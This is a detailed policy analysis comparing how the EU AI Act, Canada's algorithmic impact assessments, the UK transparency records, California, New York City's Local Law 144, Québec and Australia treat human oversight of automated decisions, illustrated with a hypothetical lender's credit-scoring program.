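### A bank's fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also write an assessment that describes their oversight before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a recruitment system does not have to write the assessment, although it must assign competent overseers.

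The assessment has six items. The bank could answer them as follows.

| Item | What the bank could write |
|---|---|
| (a) Process | The program refuses applicants who score below 620. Two underwriters read a random 300 of the 800 monthly refusals before the letters go out. Nobody reads the other 500, or the 1,200 approvals. |
| (b) Period and frequency | About 2,000 applications a month for the three years of the licence. |
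| (c) People affected | Applicants and their households, particularly recent graduates and immigrants with short credit histories. |
| (d) Risks of harm | The supplier warns that the score is less reliable for people who have had credit for under two years, so the program may wrongly refuse them more often. |
| (e) Human oversight | Underwriters can approve loans of up to $10,000 alone and larger ones with their manager's agreement. The head of consumer credit can suspend the program. |
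| (f) If harm occurs | If underwriters overturn more than 15 percent of the refusals in any group, they will read all of that group's refusals. Applicants can complain to a named office. |

Item (e) calls for "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures", in line with the supplier's instructions. It does not mention the reviewers' qualifications, the limits of their authority or their override rate. California's 2023 questions would at least have touched on all three. A bank could copy a paragraph from those instructions and add that trained staff apply it. A regulator could object that this describes the measures but not their implementation. The bank also has reason to write more, because it needs evidence that its staff meet the standard in Article 26.

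Item (f) covers internal governance, complaint procedures and the response to harm. It comes closest to the question about calibration in California's 2023 draft, but the bank must commit to a response before it has seen any overrides. In the version of the lender's figures where underwriters overturned 30 percent of refusals for short credit histories, the threshold in the table would have required them to read every such file, which would take 40 of their 75 hours a month. If the bank had promised only to take "appropriate measures", an investigator would have had no specific commitment to check.

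In similar cases the bank can rely on an earlier assessment or one the supplier has carried out. The bank would still have to write parts of (a), (e) and (f) itself, because the supplier may know the weaknesses of the score but cannot know how many underwriters the bank employs. If the bank later dismissed the underwriters, it would have to update the assessment. The 2026 amendments also let the bank refer to, or copy from, its data protection impact assessment.

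The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must produce a template covering these items. The Act sets no deadline, and Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's form produced after the June 2026 vote on the amendments, describes the official version as still in development. The delay matters because deployers must submit the completed template to the regulator. The AI Office could make item (e) more demanding by adding separate fields for training, time and authority.

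### Who can find out about the overseers

The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. When the bank uses AI to provide financial services, this authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Unlike regulators in California and Colorado, the supervisor should routinely receive an account of human oversight from every bank the duty covers. The amended law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights to obtain documents they need for their work from the supervisor.

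The public will see less. The supplier has to register a credit-scoring system in an EU database and include its instructions for use, so a journalist could read which oversight measures the supplier recommends. The bank does not have to register its use of the system or publish its assessment, so the journalist could not check whether the underwriters follow those recommendations. Public authorities must register their use and include a summary of the assessment's findings. For law enforcement, migration and border control, this information goes into a section of the database the public cannot see.

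Article 26(11) requires the bank to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The bank could meet this duty without mentioning its underwriters.

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR clearly requires an explanation of the logic only when software alone decides. If an underwriter upheld the refusal of an application, the applicant could therefore learn whether the underwriter started with the score or considered it alongside pay slips and rent receipts.

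The bank can hardly explain the system's role without saying something about the human's, but Article 86 does not expressly require it to name the underwriter or describe their training. The Article 86 right to an explanation also applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. For consumer loans, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, so they may often rely on that instead.

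### The new dates and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that deadline and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. This regulation is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still pending. EU legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date could significantly increase compliance costs.

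The delay may last much longer for existing systems. If a supplier put the first copy of a system on the market before the new date, the Act applies to that system, including copies supplied later, only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could start using an older scoring model in 2029 without assigning competent overseers or writing an assessment under this law. Suppliers often rebuild credit-scoring models as borrowers' behaviour changes, which could end the exemption, but it is uncertain how much retraining would count as a significant change. Public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

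The postponement does not mention Article 86, which formally began to apply on August 2, 2026. Someone refused a loan today could therefore argue that they already have a right to an explanation. The bank could reply that the rules classifying its system as high-risk do not apply yet, and that the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. The second argument is hard to answer, so most people probably cannot use Article 86 yet.

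Until the high-risk duties begin, the Act's main rule on staff knowledge is Article 4, on AI literacy. The same amendments weakened this rule, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The later duty to give overseers the "necessary" competence is more demanding.

Harmonised standards would make that duty more concrete. A system that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects on which the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards. Both bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The only standard they had published by then concerned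 quality management.

The draft on oversight is in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which DIN, the German standards institute, opened for comment until October 7. Its contents list includes testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers, and separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The list also includes retrospective review and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which fits the view that the Act does not require a person to approve every output. The draft is mainly for suppliers, so a bank could buy software that conforms to it and still give its underwriters too little time to review its outputs.

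Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 19, 2026 are not binding and explain only which systems are high-risk. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements. The July amendments added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to the subjects the Commission must cover, so a bank may eventually get official advice on what "competence" and "support" mean.

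## Published assessments of government systems in Canada and the United Kingdom

Canadian federal departments must publish their accounts of human oversight, so someone refused a visa or benefit can read how the department describes its officers' part in such decisions. Under the EU AI Act, a bank will send its account to a supervisor, and its customers will not see it.

The duty comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat sets management rules for the federal government, and departments have had to comply with this one since April 2020. It covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in an administrative decision, such as granting a permit. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes cases where an officer makes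 the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer, as a business sometimes can in California. But the Directive is internal policy. It sets no fines and offers applicants no compensation, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that ignores it.

### From answers to an impact level

Canadian government departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they start designing a system and again before they put it into use. They publish the second version. The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

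The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum score, determines the impact level.

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose a federal department ran the hypothetical lender's program to make small-business loans, using the same secret credit score. Its answers might produce these subtotals:

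| Area | Answers that add risk | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The program serves disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System | Another company built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | The formula is a trade secret | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | It affects people's economic interests | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | A refusal is difficult to reverse | 28 | 52 |
| Data | It uses personal information from several sources | 31 | 55 |
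| **Total** | | **90** | **169** |

A score of 90 points is 53 percent, which puts the system at Level III. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, or 79 percent of the maximum, the score stays at 90. If it earns 62, it passes the 80 percent threshold, and the score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, which puts the system at Level II.

At Level III a person must make every final decision, while at Level II the software can. Reading all 2,000 monthly applications would take 500 hours, and one mitigation point could remove the need to do so. That point could come from an answer unrelated to reviewers, such as keeping the data on a closed computer system. The same is true for any system with a raw score between 87 and 99.

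The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. On risk questions, though, the rule benefits departments that don't know the answer. A department that didn't know whether its supplier's formula was hard to explain would score the same as one that knew the formula was simple.

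The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a machine-learning system for employment insurance workloads, rated Level I with a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department probably used an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in which the maximum scores were 126 and 46. On that scale, the raw score is 24 percent and the mitigation score is 63 percent, which is too low to qualify for a deduction from the raw score. Three more risk points would have put the system in Level II. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reports that the Secretariat has changed the tool's questions and scoring over time and calls the tool a work in progress, so readers can't safely compare scores from different years.

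### Questions about officers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording that accompanied the latest revision of the Directive. Several of its questions are similar to the five that summarize California's 2023 draft.

| Question about the human role | Closest Canadian questions |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The name of the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program; whether the department has assigned accountability for the system; whether the audit trail identifies the authorized decision-maker |
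| What must reviewers understand? | What the output is and how to interpret it; whether there has been training on automation bias |
| Can they override the outcome? | Whether there is a process for logging overrides |
| Do their corrections change the system? | Whether users can give feedback, and how it informs updates |
| What protects people when nobody reviews the output? | Why the department preferred automation, if it considered other processes; how people can challenge a decision |

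Canada's assessment is strongest on calibration. A department must describe how it uses feedback from its officers or explain why it collects none. The assessment is much weaker on authority. The loan department could answer "yes" to the question about an override log, and the public would learn that a log existed but not that it contained 24 overrides in 300 cases. The assessment has no question about the time officers spend on each file or the limits of their power.

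Departments must also choose between "full automation" and "partial automation", and describe the system's role. Partial automation means the system supports an officer with an assessment, recommendation or other output. This would include cases where the officer studies every file and cases where the officer clicks "confirm" on a list.

In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for work permits, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) gave the respondent's name as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A", so readers could not tell whom to contact. The newer question about the assistant deputy minister lets them identify at least one senior official to hold responsible, though that official has probably never handled an application.

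The human role has only a modest effect on the score. The choice between full and partial automation is one of 20 impact questions worth 52 points together. At the average of 2.6 points, it would account for about 1.5 percent of the total. Six mitigation questions concern the decision-maker's identity, override logs, user feedback, recourse, impartiality and training on automation bias. If each had the average weight for its area, a department that answered "no" to all six would lose about 11 points. It can lose 15 and still get the deduction. These figures are rough because the weights vary, but a department could plausibly earn credit for good mitigation while doing little to help its officers disagree with the software.

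### What each level requires

The level matters more than the score itself. Before the latest revision, the Directive set these requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
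| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | Published, for common results | Given to the person with any refusal | Given to the person with any refusal | Given to the person with any refusal |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

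At every level, departments also had to tell people about any recourse they had. Levels III and IV required a human decision-maker and also "specific human intervention points" earlier in the process. That wording would help with a system like the Durham police's risk tool, because a department would have had to identify where else a person could step in.

Oddly, the table required training courses only from the level where a person already had to make the decision. At Level II, where software could refuse people by itself, the staff who handled their complaints needed only documentation.

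The Secretariat amended the Directive on June 24, 2025, after its fourth review. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments made systems more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. Human involvement still increases with the impact level, which also determines the type of peer review. Departments must now approve their assessments as well as review and update them.

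The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposals that preceded the amendments, dealt with officers in more detail. They would have:

- required training at every level, suited to the employee's role;
- let people override the software at every level, including where it normally decides alone;
- had officers at Levels III and IV check each output "for accuracy and appropriateness";
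- required departments to document overrides and complaints, and use them to find and correct problems;
- told refused applicants how officers had used the output.

The proposal on overrides is similar to what California's 2023 draft called calibration, but stronger, because the draft would only have required a business to say whether it made such corrections. Under the proposal, the loan department would have had to investigate why 18 of its 24 overrides involved short credit histories, but it would not have had to publish the answer.

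### Sorting visitor visa applications

IRCC's system for temporary resident visas (commonly called visitor visas) is a useful test of how much an outsider can learn from these publications. The department started in 2018 with a pilot on online applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reports that by 2020 the department was running three such systems, including one for online applications from India. In January 2022, the department extended the approach to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

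IRCC published the assessment on January 21, 2022, three days before it announced the expansion. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, gives the impact level as II.

An officer normally decides whether a visitor is eligible, which includes whether the person is likely to leave at the end of the visit, and whether the visitor is admissible, which covers matters such as criminal records and security. The software approves the eligibility of routine applications, and an officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. The software's rules come partly from officers and partly from data analysis. Routine applicants include certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa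 Applications* (2022). The software sorts the remaining files by complexity and passes them to officers, who assess eligibility.

IRCC (2022) stated that officers make the final decision on every application, that only an officer can refuse one, and that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications". These statements are more specific than a promise of human oversight, and an applicant's lawyer could check them against the file.

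The published assessments do not mention that, on a routine file, the software settles eligibility before the application reaches the officer who makes the "final decision". That officer has authority over the outcome but may not have considered eligibility, which is half of the question. The assessments also do not mention that the applicant has no reason to complain about this, since the software found them eligible.

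The other omission affects people who are refused. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software approves the eligibility of 400, and officers refuse 300 of the other 600. Before the software, officers would have refused 30% of the applicants they assessed. Now they refuse 50%, and they know that the software did not classify any of these applications as routine. This might lead an officer to read a borderline file less generously, even though the system has not recommended refusing anyone. Sending officers some routine files for a full assessment, without marking them, would weaken this effect and let the department compare officers' decisions with the software's.

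IRCC gave its visa officers the final say, although the Directive would have allowed software to decide alone at impact Level II. IRCC does let software make the final decision to approve some applications for electronic travel authorizations, which many visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying. It did not have to assess that software because it developed the system before assessments were compulsory.

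IRCC also doesn't need an assessment for a tool that only assigns files to officers, such as the one for study permits, because the Directive focuses on decisions and recommendations. But sorting can affect which officer reads an application and how long the applicant waits. IRCC assessed the visitor visa triage because it is part of a model that also approves eligibility.

The visa system's peer review offers limited assurance. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, conducted it in 2018, before the Directive existed. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the portal entry that includes the review, acknowledges that the review "does not cover all considerations" related to the Directive. For a similar work permit model, IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes a review by data scientists at another federal department,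 Global Affairs Canada, who worked from documents IRCC supplied. Reviewers working from documents can find a faulty rule, but they can't find out whether officers read the files.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant argued that software had made the decision. The case concerned Chinook, a separate Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada tool that displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet. The Federal Court judge found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the question was whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether the department had used artificial intelligence. The Amsterdam court that ruled against Uber had instead examined what the reviewers knew and could do. Under the Canadian approach, a refusal with sound written reasons can stand even if the officer spent very little time on it.

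The published assessments can still help applicants. In its summary of the World Privacy Forum's report, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the assessments to understand how algorithms affect decisions about his clients. For example, a lawyer who knows that software approves only routine files can point out an earlier visa that the department may have overlooked.

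### The United Kingdom's transparency records

British government departments use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The government has no scoring system for these tools. It announced in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for central departments, and later extended it to some other public bodies. Departments can leave out information for reasons such as national security.

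Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer technical part, which includes six fields about the decision process. If a British department ran the small-business loan program, it could complete those fields as follows.

| Field | What the department could write |
|---|---|
| How the tool fits into the process | The program refuses applicants who score below 620. |
| What information it provides to staff | Underwriters see the score and the full credit report, but not the factors behind the score. |
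| Frequency and scale of use | 2,000 applications a month, of which the program refuses 800. |
| Human decisions and review | Two underwriters read 300 refusals before the letters go out. They can approve loans of up to $10,000 alone. |
| Required training | A half-day course on the score's weaknesses. |
| Appeals and review | Applicants can ask for an underwriter who has not seen their file. |

The UK fields are better suited to describing human involvement than Canada's yes-or-no questions, because the department has to explain what people decide and what they see. Someone comparing the third and fourth rows would notice that 500 refusals are sent without staff reading them. But departments answer in their own words, and the standard does not require them to report an override rate. A department could fill in the field with only "a trained member of staff always makes the final decision"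 and not reveal whether that person ever disagrees with the tool.

A British record also has no direct consequences, so a department can publish one showing that nobody reviews a system's output and keep using the system. In Canada, a person must make the final decision if a department's system reaches Level III. A British department's duty to offer safeguards to the person affected comes from data protection law, which applies whether or not the department has published a record.

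Publication was slow at first. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the government said registration would be compulsory. Departments then published a batch of records, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that there were only 33 records in January 2025 and criticized the lack of progress.

Counting the records doesn't show how many are missing, because nobody outside government has a complete list of the tools in use. Canada has begun to address this with a federal AI Register, which the government compiled from sources that include its published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and replies to access-to-information requests. A researcher can look for systems that appear in the register but have no assessment. Some will lack one for a good reason, since many AI tools play no part in decisions about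 people. The government describes the register as an early version and plans to replace it with one that it updates regularly.

### California's empty inventory

California's privacy rules cover businesses, not state agencies. A separate 2023 law requires the state's Department of Technology to inventory the agencies' "high-risk" automated decision systems, which it defines as those that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The inventory must describe the decisions each system makes or supports, the data it uses, and measures to reduce its risks, including any way to contest a decision.

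The news organization CalMatters reported in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had answered the department's survey and that none had reported a high-risk system. The department relied on the agencies' own answers. CalMatters pointed out that the state's prisons use scores that predict whether people will reoffend, and that the unemployment agency had used software to screen claims for fraud during the pandemic and had stopped payments on 1.1 million of them. The state's Legislative Analyst later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

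California's definition covers systems that merely assist a person, so agencies there could not properly exclude a tool just because an employee had the final say. They may have reasoned that a score an employee could ignore did not really affect the decision, much as British employers told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported managers. A Canadian department that plays down its system still has to publish the answers behind its score, and critics can dispute each one, whereas a California agency that reports no high-risk systems publishes no description of its reviewers.

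## Notices that say only whether a human decides: New York City, Québec and Australia

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to audit hiring software and notify candidates, but only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision. Each employer judges this for itself, just as California's state agencies each judged their own software and so could report that they had no high-risk systems. Privacy laws in Québec and Australia also require notice of automated decisions. Under all three laws, an organisation has to disclose little or nothing about the people who take part.

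### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. Employers have needed independent bias audits of such tools since July 5, 2023, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary of it. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

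The audit compares how the software treats people by sex and by race or ethnicity. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 500 men (40 percent) and 120 of 400 women (30 percent). The "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, although a low one could help someone suing under discrimination law. An auditor may examine other features of the tool but does not have to, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Because the ratio is calculated from the software's recommendations, it would be 0.75 whether managers carefully reconsidered the women the software rejected or never opened their applications.

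The notice must tell candidates that the employer will use a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. It must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, though the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one. The notice does not have to mention who else reads the application or whether that person can disagree with the software.

### How the city narrowed "substantially assist"

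In ordinary English, a score substantially assists a recruiter who leans on it while reading an application. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, adopted a narrower meaning in its 2023 rules. They cover an employer only if it:

- relies solely on the software's output and considers no other factors;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
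- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

An employer might combine a software score with an interview and a written test. The law applies if the score counts for 40 percent and the other two for 30 percent each, but not if each counts for a third, even though the score matters nearly as much. Few managers work with percentages, and one who forms an overall impression from an application and the score has no weights for an inspector to examine.

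Ranked lists are also hard to classify. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the first 50 applications, the employer could fairly say that the recruiter made the decisions about those 50. But the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 950, so the better reading is that the employer relied solely on the software for them and needs an audit.

An employer that decides it is outside the law does not have to report or explain that conclusion to anyone, so the city has no obvious reason to investigate. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them. Legally, that is an overstatement, because DCWP can investigate and disagree.

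### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a separate count that found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

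The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or not for jobs in the city. Others may have used it but given the score no more weight than an interview. The students could not see inside the hiring process, so they could not tell these employers from ones that should have published an audit and did not, which is the problem the study's title refers to. On this evidence alone, the number in breach could be anything from none to 373.

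The law also gives employers a reason to settle doubts about whether it applies in their own favour. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.6 for Black women must publish that ratio if it keeps using the tool in a way the law covers. If it reduces the weight of the score until the law no longer applies, it doesn't have to publish anything.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance templates, reports that the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among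 32 companies, while DCWP had found one among the same companies.

The 17 possible breaches suggest that the city was missing problems that other officials could find. They do not show that more than half the companies broke the law, because the breaches are only possible ones and one company could account for several.

According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. As a result, applicants often did not know that software was screening them. As in California, people who never receive a notice have little reason to complain that it is missing. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) lists the audit's other findings, including limited proactive enforcement, inconsistent complaint intake and incomplete documentation.

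DCWP has since committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. The basic duties appear unchanged, since *Designing for Ethical AI* (August 2026) still describes a yearly audit, a public summary, notices and penalties that start at $500 for a first violation. More inspections should catch employers that reject people by software alone. They will help less against an employer that claims to give the score and an interview equal weight, unless inspectors also examine how its managers made particular decisions.

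### Québec: notice, reasons and observations

Section 12.1 of Québec's private-sector privacy act covers only decisions that software makes alone. It applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on automated processing". Unlike the GDPR, it does not require the decision to have a serious effect, so it can cover a refused store discount as well as a refused mortgage. The section came into force on September 22, 2023, two years after the amending law received assent, according to *Amended Private Sector Act*, an unofficial text from the law firm Lavery.

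Suppose the hypothetical lender operated in Montréal. It would have three duties towards the 500 applicants whose monthly refusals nobody reads.

The lender must tell applicants that the decision was exclusively automated, no later than when it gives them the decision. One sentence in the refusal letter would be enough. The duty also applies to approvals, so the 1,200 people the program approves should get the same sentence.

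Unless an applicant asks for more, she gets only the sentence in the letter. If she asks, the lender must tell her which personal information it used, the reasons and the principal factors and parameters behind the decision, and that she has a right to correct the information. She might learn that she scored 590, that the cut-off was 620, and that her short credit history was the main factor.

The lender must let her submit observations to a member of staff who is "in a position to review the decision". An underwriter with access to the file and authority to approve the loan would probably qualify, but a call-centre worker who can only pass on complaints would not.

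Section 12.1 requires much less of this employee than Colorado's 2026 act requires of reviewers. It sets no training standard or deadline, and it does not require written reasons for upholding the refusal. It expressly requires only that the applicant have a chance to submit observations to someone who could review the decision, not that anyone review it. A court would probably expect the employee to consider the observations, since the chance to submit them would otherwise be pointless, but the applicant might have trouble proving that nobody had.

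Two explanations of Québec's Law 25 differ on how much a person must do before a decision stops being exclusively automated. *Law 25*, by the accounting and consulting firm RCGT, defines exclusively automated decisions as those made "without any human involvement". Torys (2022), a law firm, describes the same provision as covering decisions made "without independent human judgment". If a clerk at the lender clicked "confirm" on all 500 refusals, there would be some human involvement but no independent judgment, so all three duties would still apply under Torys's description but not under RCGT's.

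The second reading protects applicants better and is closer to the approach of European regulators, who treat token review as no review. The first reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "exclusively". Unlike California's rules, which set three conditions for a qualifying reviewer, section 12.1 has no definition that would settle which reading is correct.

Applicants whose files an underwriter reads get none of the three protections under section 12.1. They can still request information about how a business processes their data, which BLG's *Québec Privacy Law Reform* lists among the act's new individual rights. Adding a reviewer also does not remove the duty to assess privacy risks. Shankaran, the founder of a software company, explains that a business must do this before any project that creates or modifies a system involving personal information. Section 12.1 does not entitle an applicant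 to see the assessment.

### Australia: two lists in a privacy policy

Australia's new duty begins on December 10, 2026, and covers decisions that people make with substantial help from software. It applies to federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover of more than A$3 million, and some others. The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), sets out three conditions in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026):

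- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests;
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The program's contribution is substantial if it is a key factor in a human's decision, and direct if it is directly connected with making the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a spreadsheet formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and a worker relies on the scores to decide whom to help first. This formula meets both tests. A formula that only calculated callers' ages from their dates of birth might be directly related to the decision but would not be substantially related.

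The words "arranged for" put the duty on the organisation that uses the program for its decisions. An employer that buys software to rank applicants has to disclose it, but a company that only develops and hosts such software does not. The amending act applies the duty to decisions made from December 10, even if the organisation set up the system earlier.

The organisation must list in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information these programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. It can leave out commercially confidential details. The hypothetical lender might write:

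> We use your income, debts and credit history to assess loan applications. Our software approves or refuses some applications by itself. For others, it produces a score that our staff use to decide.

That would probably be enough. A reader would not learn that two underwriters see 300 of the 800 refusals, that they can approve loans on their own only up to $10,000, or that they disagree with the program 8 percent of the time. An applicant also could not tell which of the last two sentences applied to her, because the lender makes the same kind of decision in both ways and "loan refusals" belongs on both lists.

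The duty is also limited to the privacy policy, so only people who look for the information will find it. The OAIC acknowledges that the duty is "less onerous" than a new Western Australian rule and gives people no right to be notified, to request information or to contest a decision. Since July 1, 2026, the state rule has required the organisations it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain the process on request and let people ask for human intervention. In the OAIC's research, 89 percent of Australians believed they should have the right to know when automated decisions that could affect them use their personal information.

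### When a person makes the final decision

In May 2026, the OAIC asked for views on a hypothetical agency whose staff use a chatbot to assess elderly people for aged-care support. The chatbot summarises each person's profile and recommends whether to find them eligible, and an employee always makes the final decision. The OAIC asked whether the chatbot's work was substantially and directly related to the decision but did not give an answer.

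Australia's privacy regulator announced its guidance in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) at the end of September. *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the law firm HopgoodGanim's account of the regulator's September fact sheet, explains that human approval does not automatically end the duty to disclose. An employer that uses AI to recommend annual bonuses may still have to disclose this, even if a manager approves the final amounts. This depends on factors including how much the manager relies on the output, whether the manager can override it, and how closely the program is integrated into the process. *Automated decision-making transparency* (Rountree, Bloch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guidance is not binding but will indicate how the regulator interprets the law.

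On those factors, the aged-care agency would probably have to disclose its chatbot, because staff base their decisions on its recommendation. The duty is less clear for a chatbot that only writes summaries. According to HopgoodGanim, summarising a document does not generally trigger the duty unless the output substantially informs the decision. The summary may be a convenience if staff also read the whole file. If they read only the summary, the agency should disclose the chatbot, because anything it left out cannot affect the decision.

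An organisation therefore must examine how its reviewers work to classify its decisions, but it does not have to publish what it finds. The lender would have good reason to look at its 24 overrides in 300 cases when working out how far its underwriters rely on the score. The Australian duty does not require an organisation to explain who is responsible for an AI system, although British guidance that the OAIC cites as a model of good practice includes this.

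### What an organisation gains by claiming a human decision

The three laws reward a claim of human judgment differently.

| Law | Effect of a genuine human decision | What a false claim could avoid |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Can end the duties, if the score does not outweigh every other criterion or overrule other conclusions | The audit, its publication and the notices |
| Québec, section 12.1 | Ends the duties | The notice, the reasons and the chance to submit observations |
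| Australia, privacy-policy duty | Moves the decision to the second list, if software was a key factor | Very little |

In New York and Québec, as under California's similar threshold, an organisation can save money by exaggerating what its reviewers do. The incentive to exaggerate grows with the cost of complying. A New York employer that accepts that the law covers it must pay for an audit every year and publish the result, even if it is unfavourable. An employer that wrongly decides the law does not cover it risks a first penalty of $500 if the city finds out.

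Such thresholds are defensible because auditing every program that a manager glances at would cost a lot and might protect few people. A threshold could also encourage employers to give managers real discretion, which would help candidates whom the software misjudges. But an employer can escape New York City's law by cutting a score's weight from 40 percent to a third, which would leave most candidates no better off.

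An Australian employer gains less from overstating its manager's role, because it still has to disclose software that was a key factor. The employer still classifies its own software, so it could claim that the software was *not* a key factor. But the duty requires so little that avoiding it would save only a few sentences in a privacy policy, which is hardly worth a dispute with the regulator.

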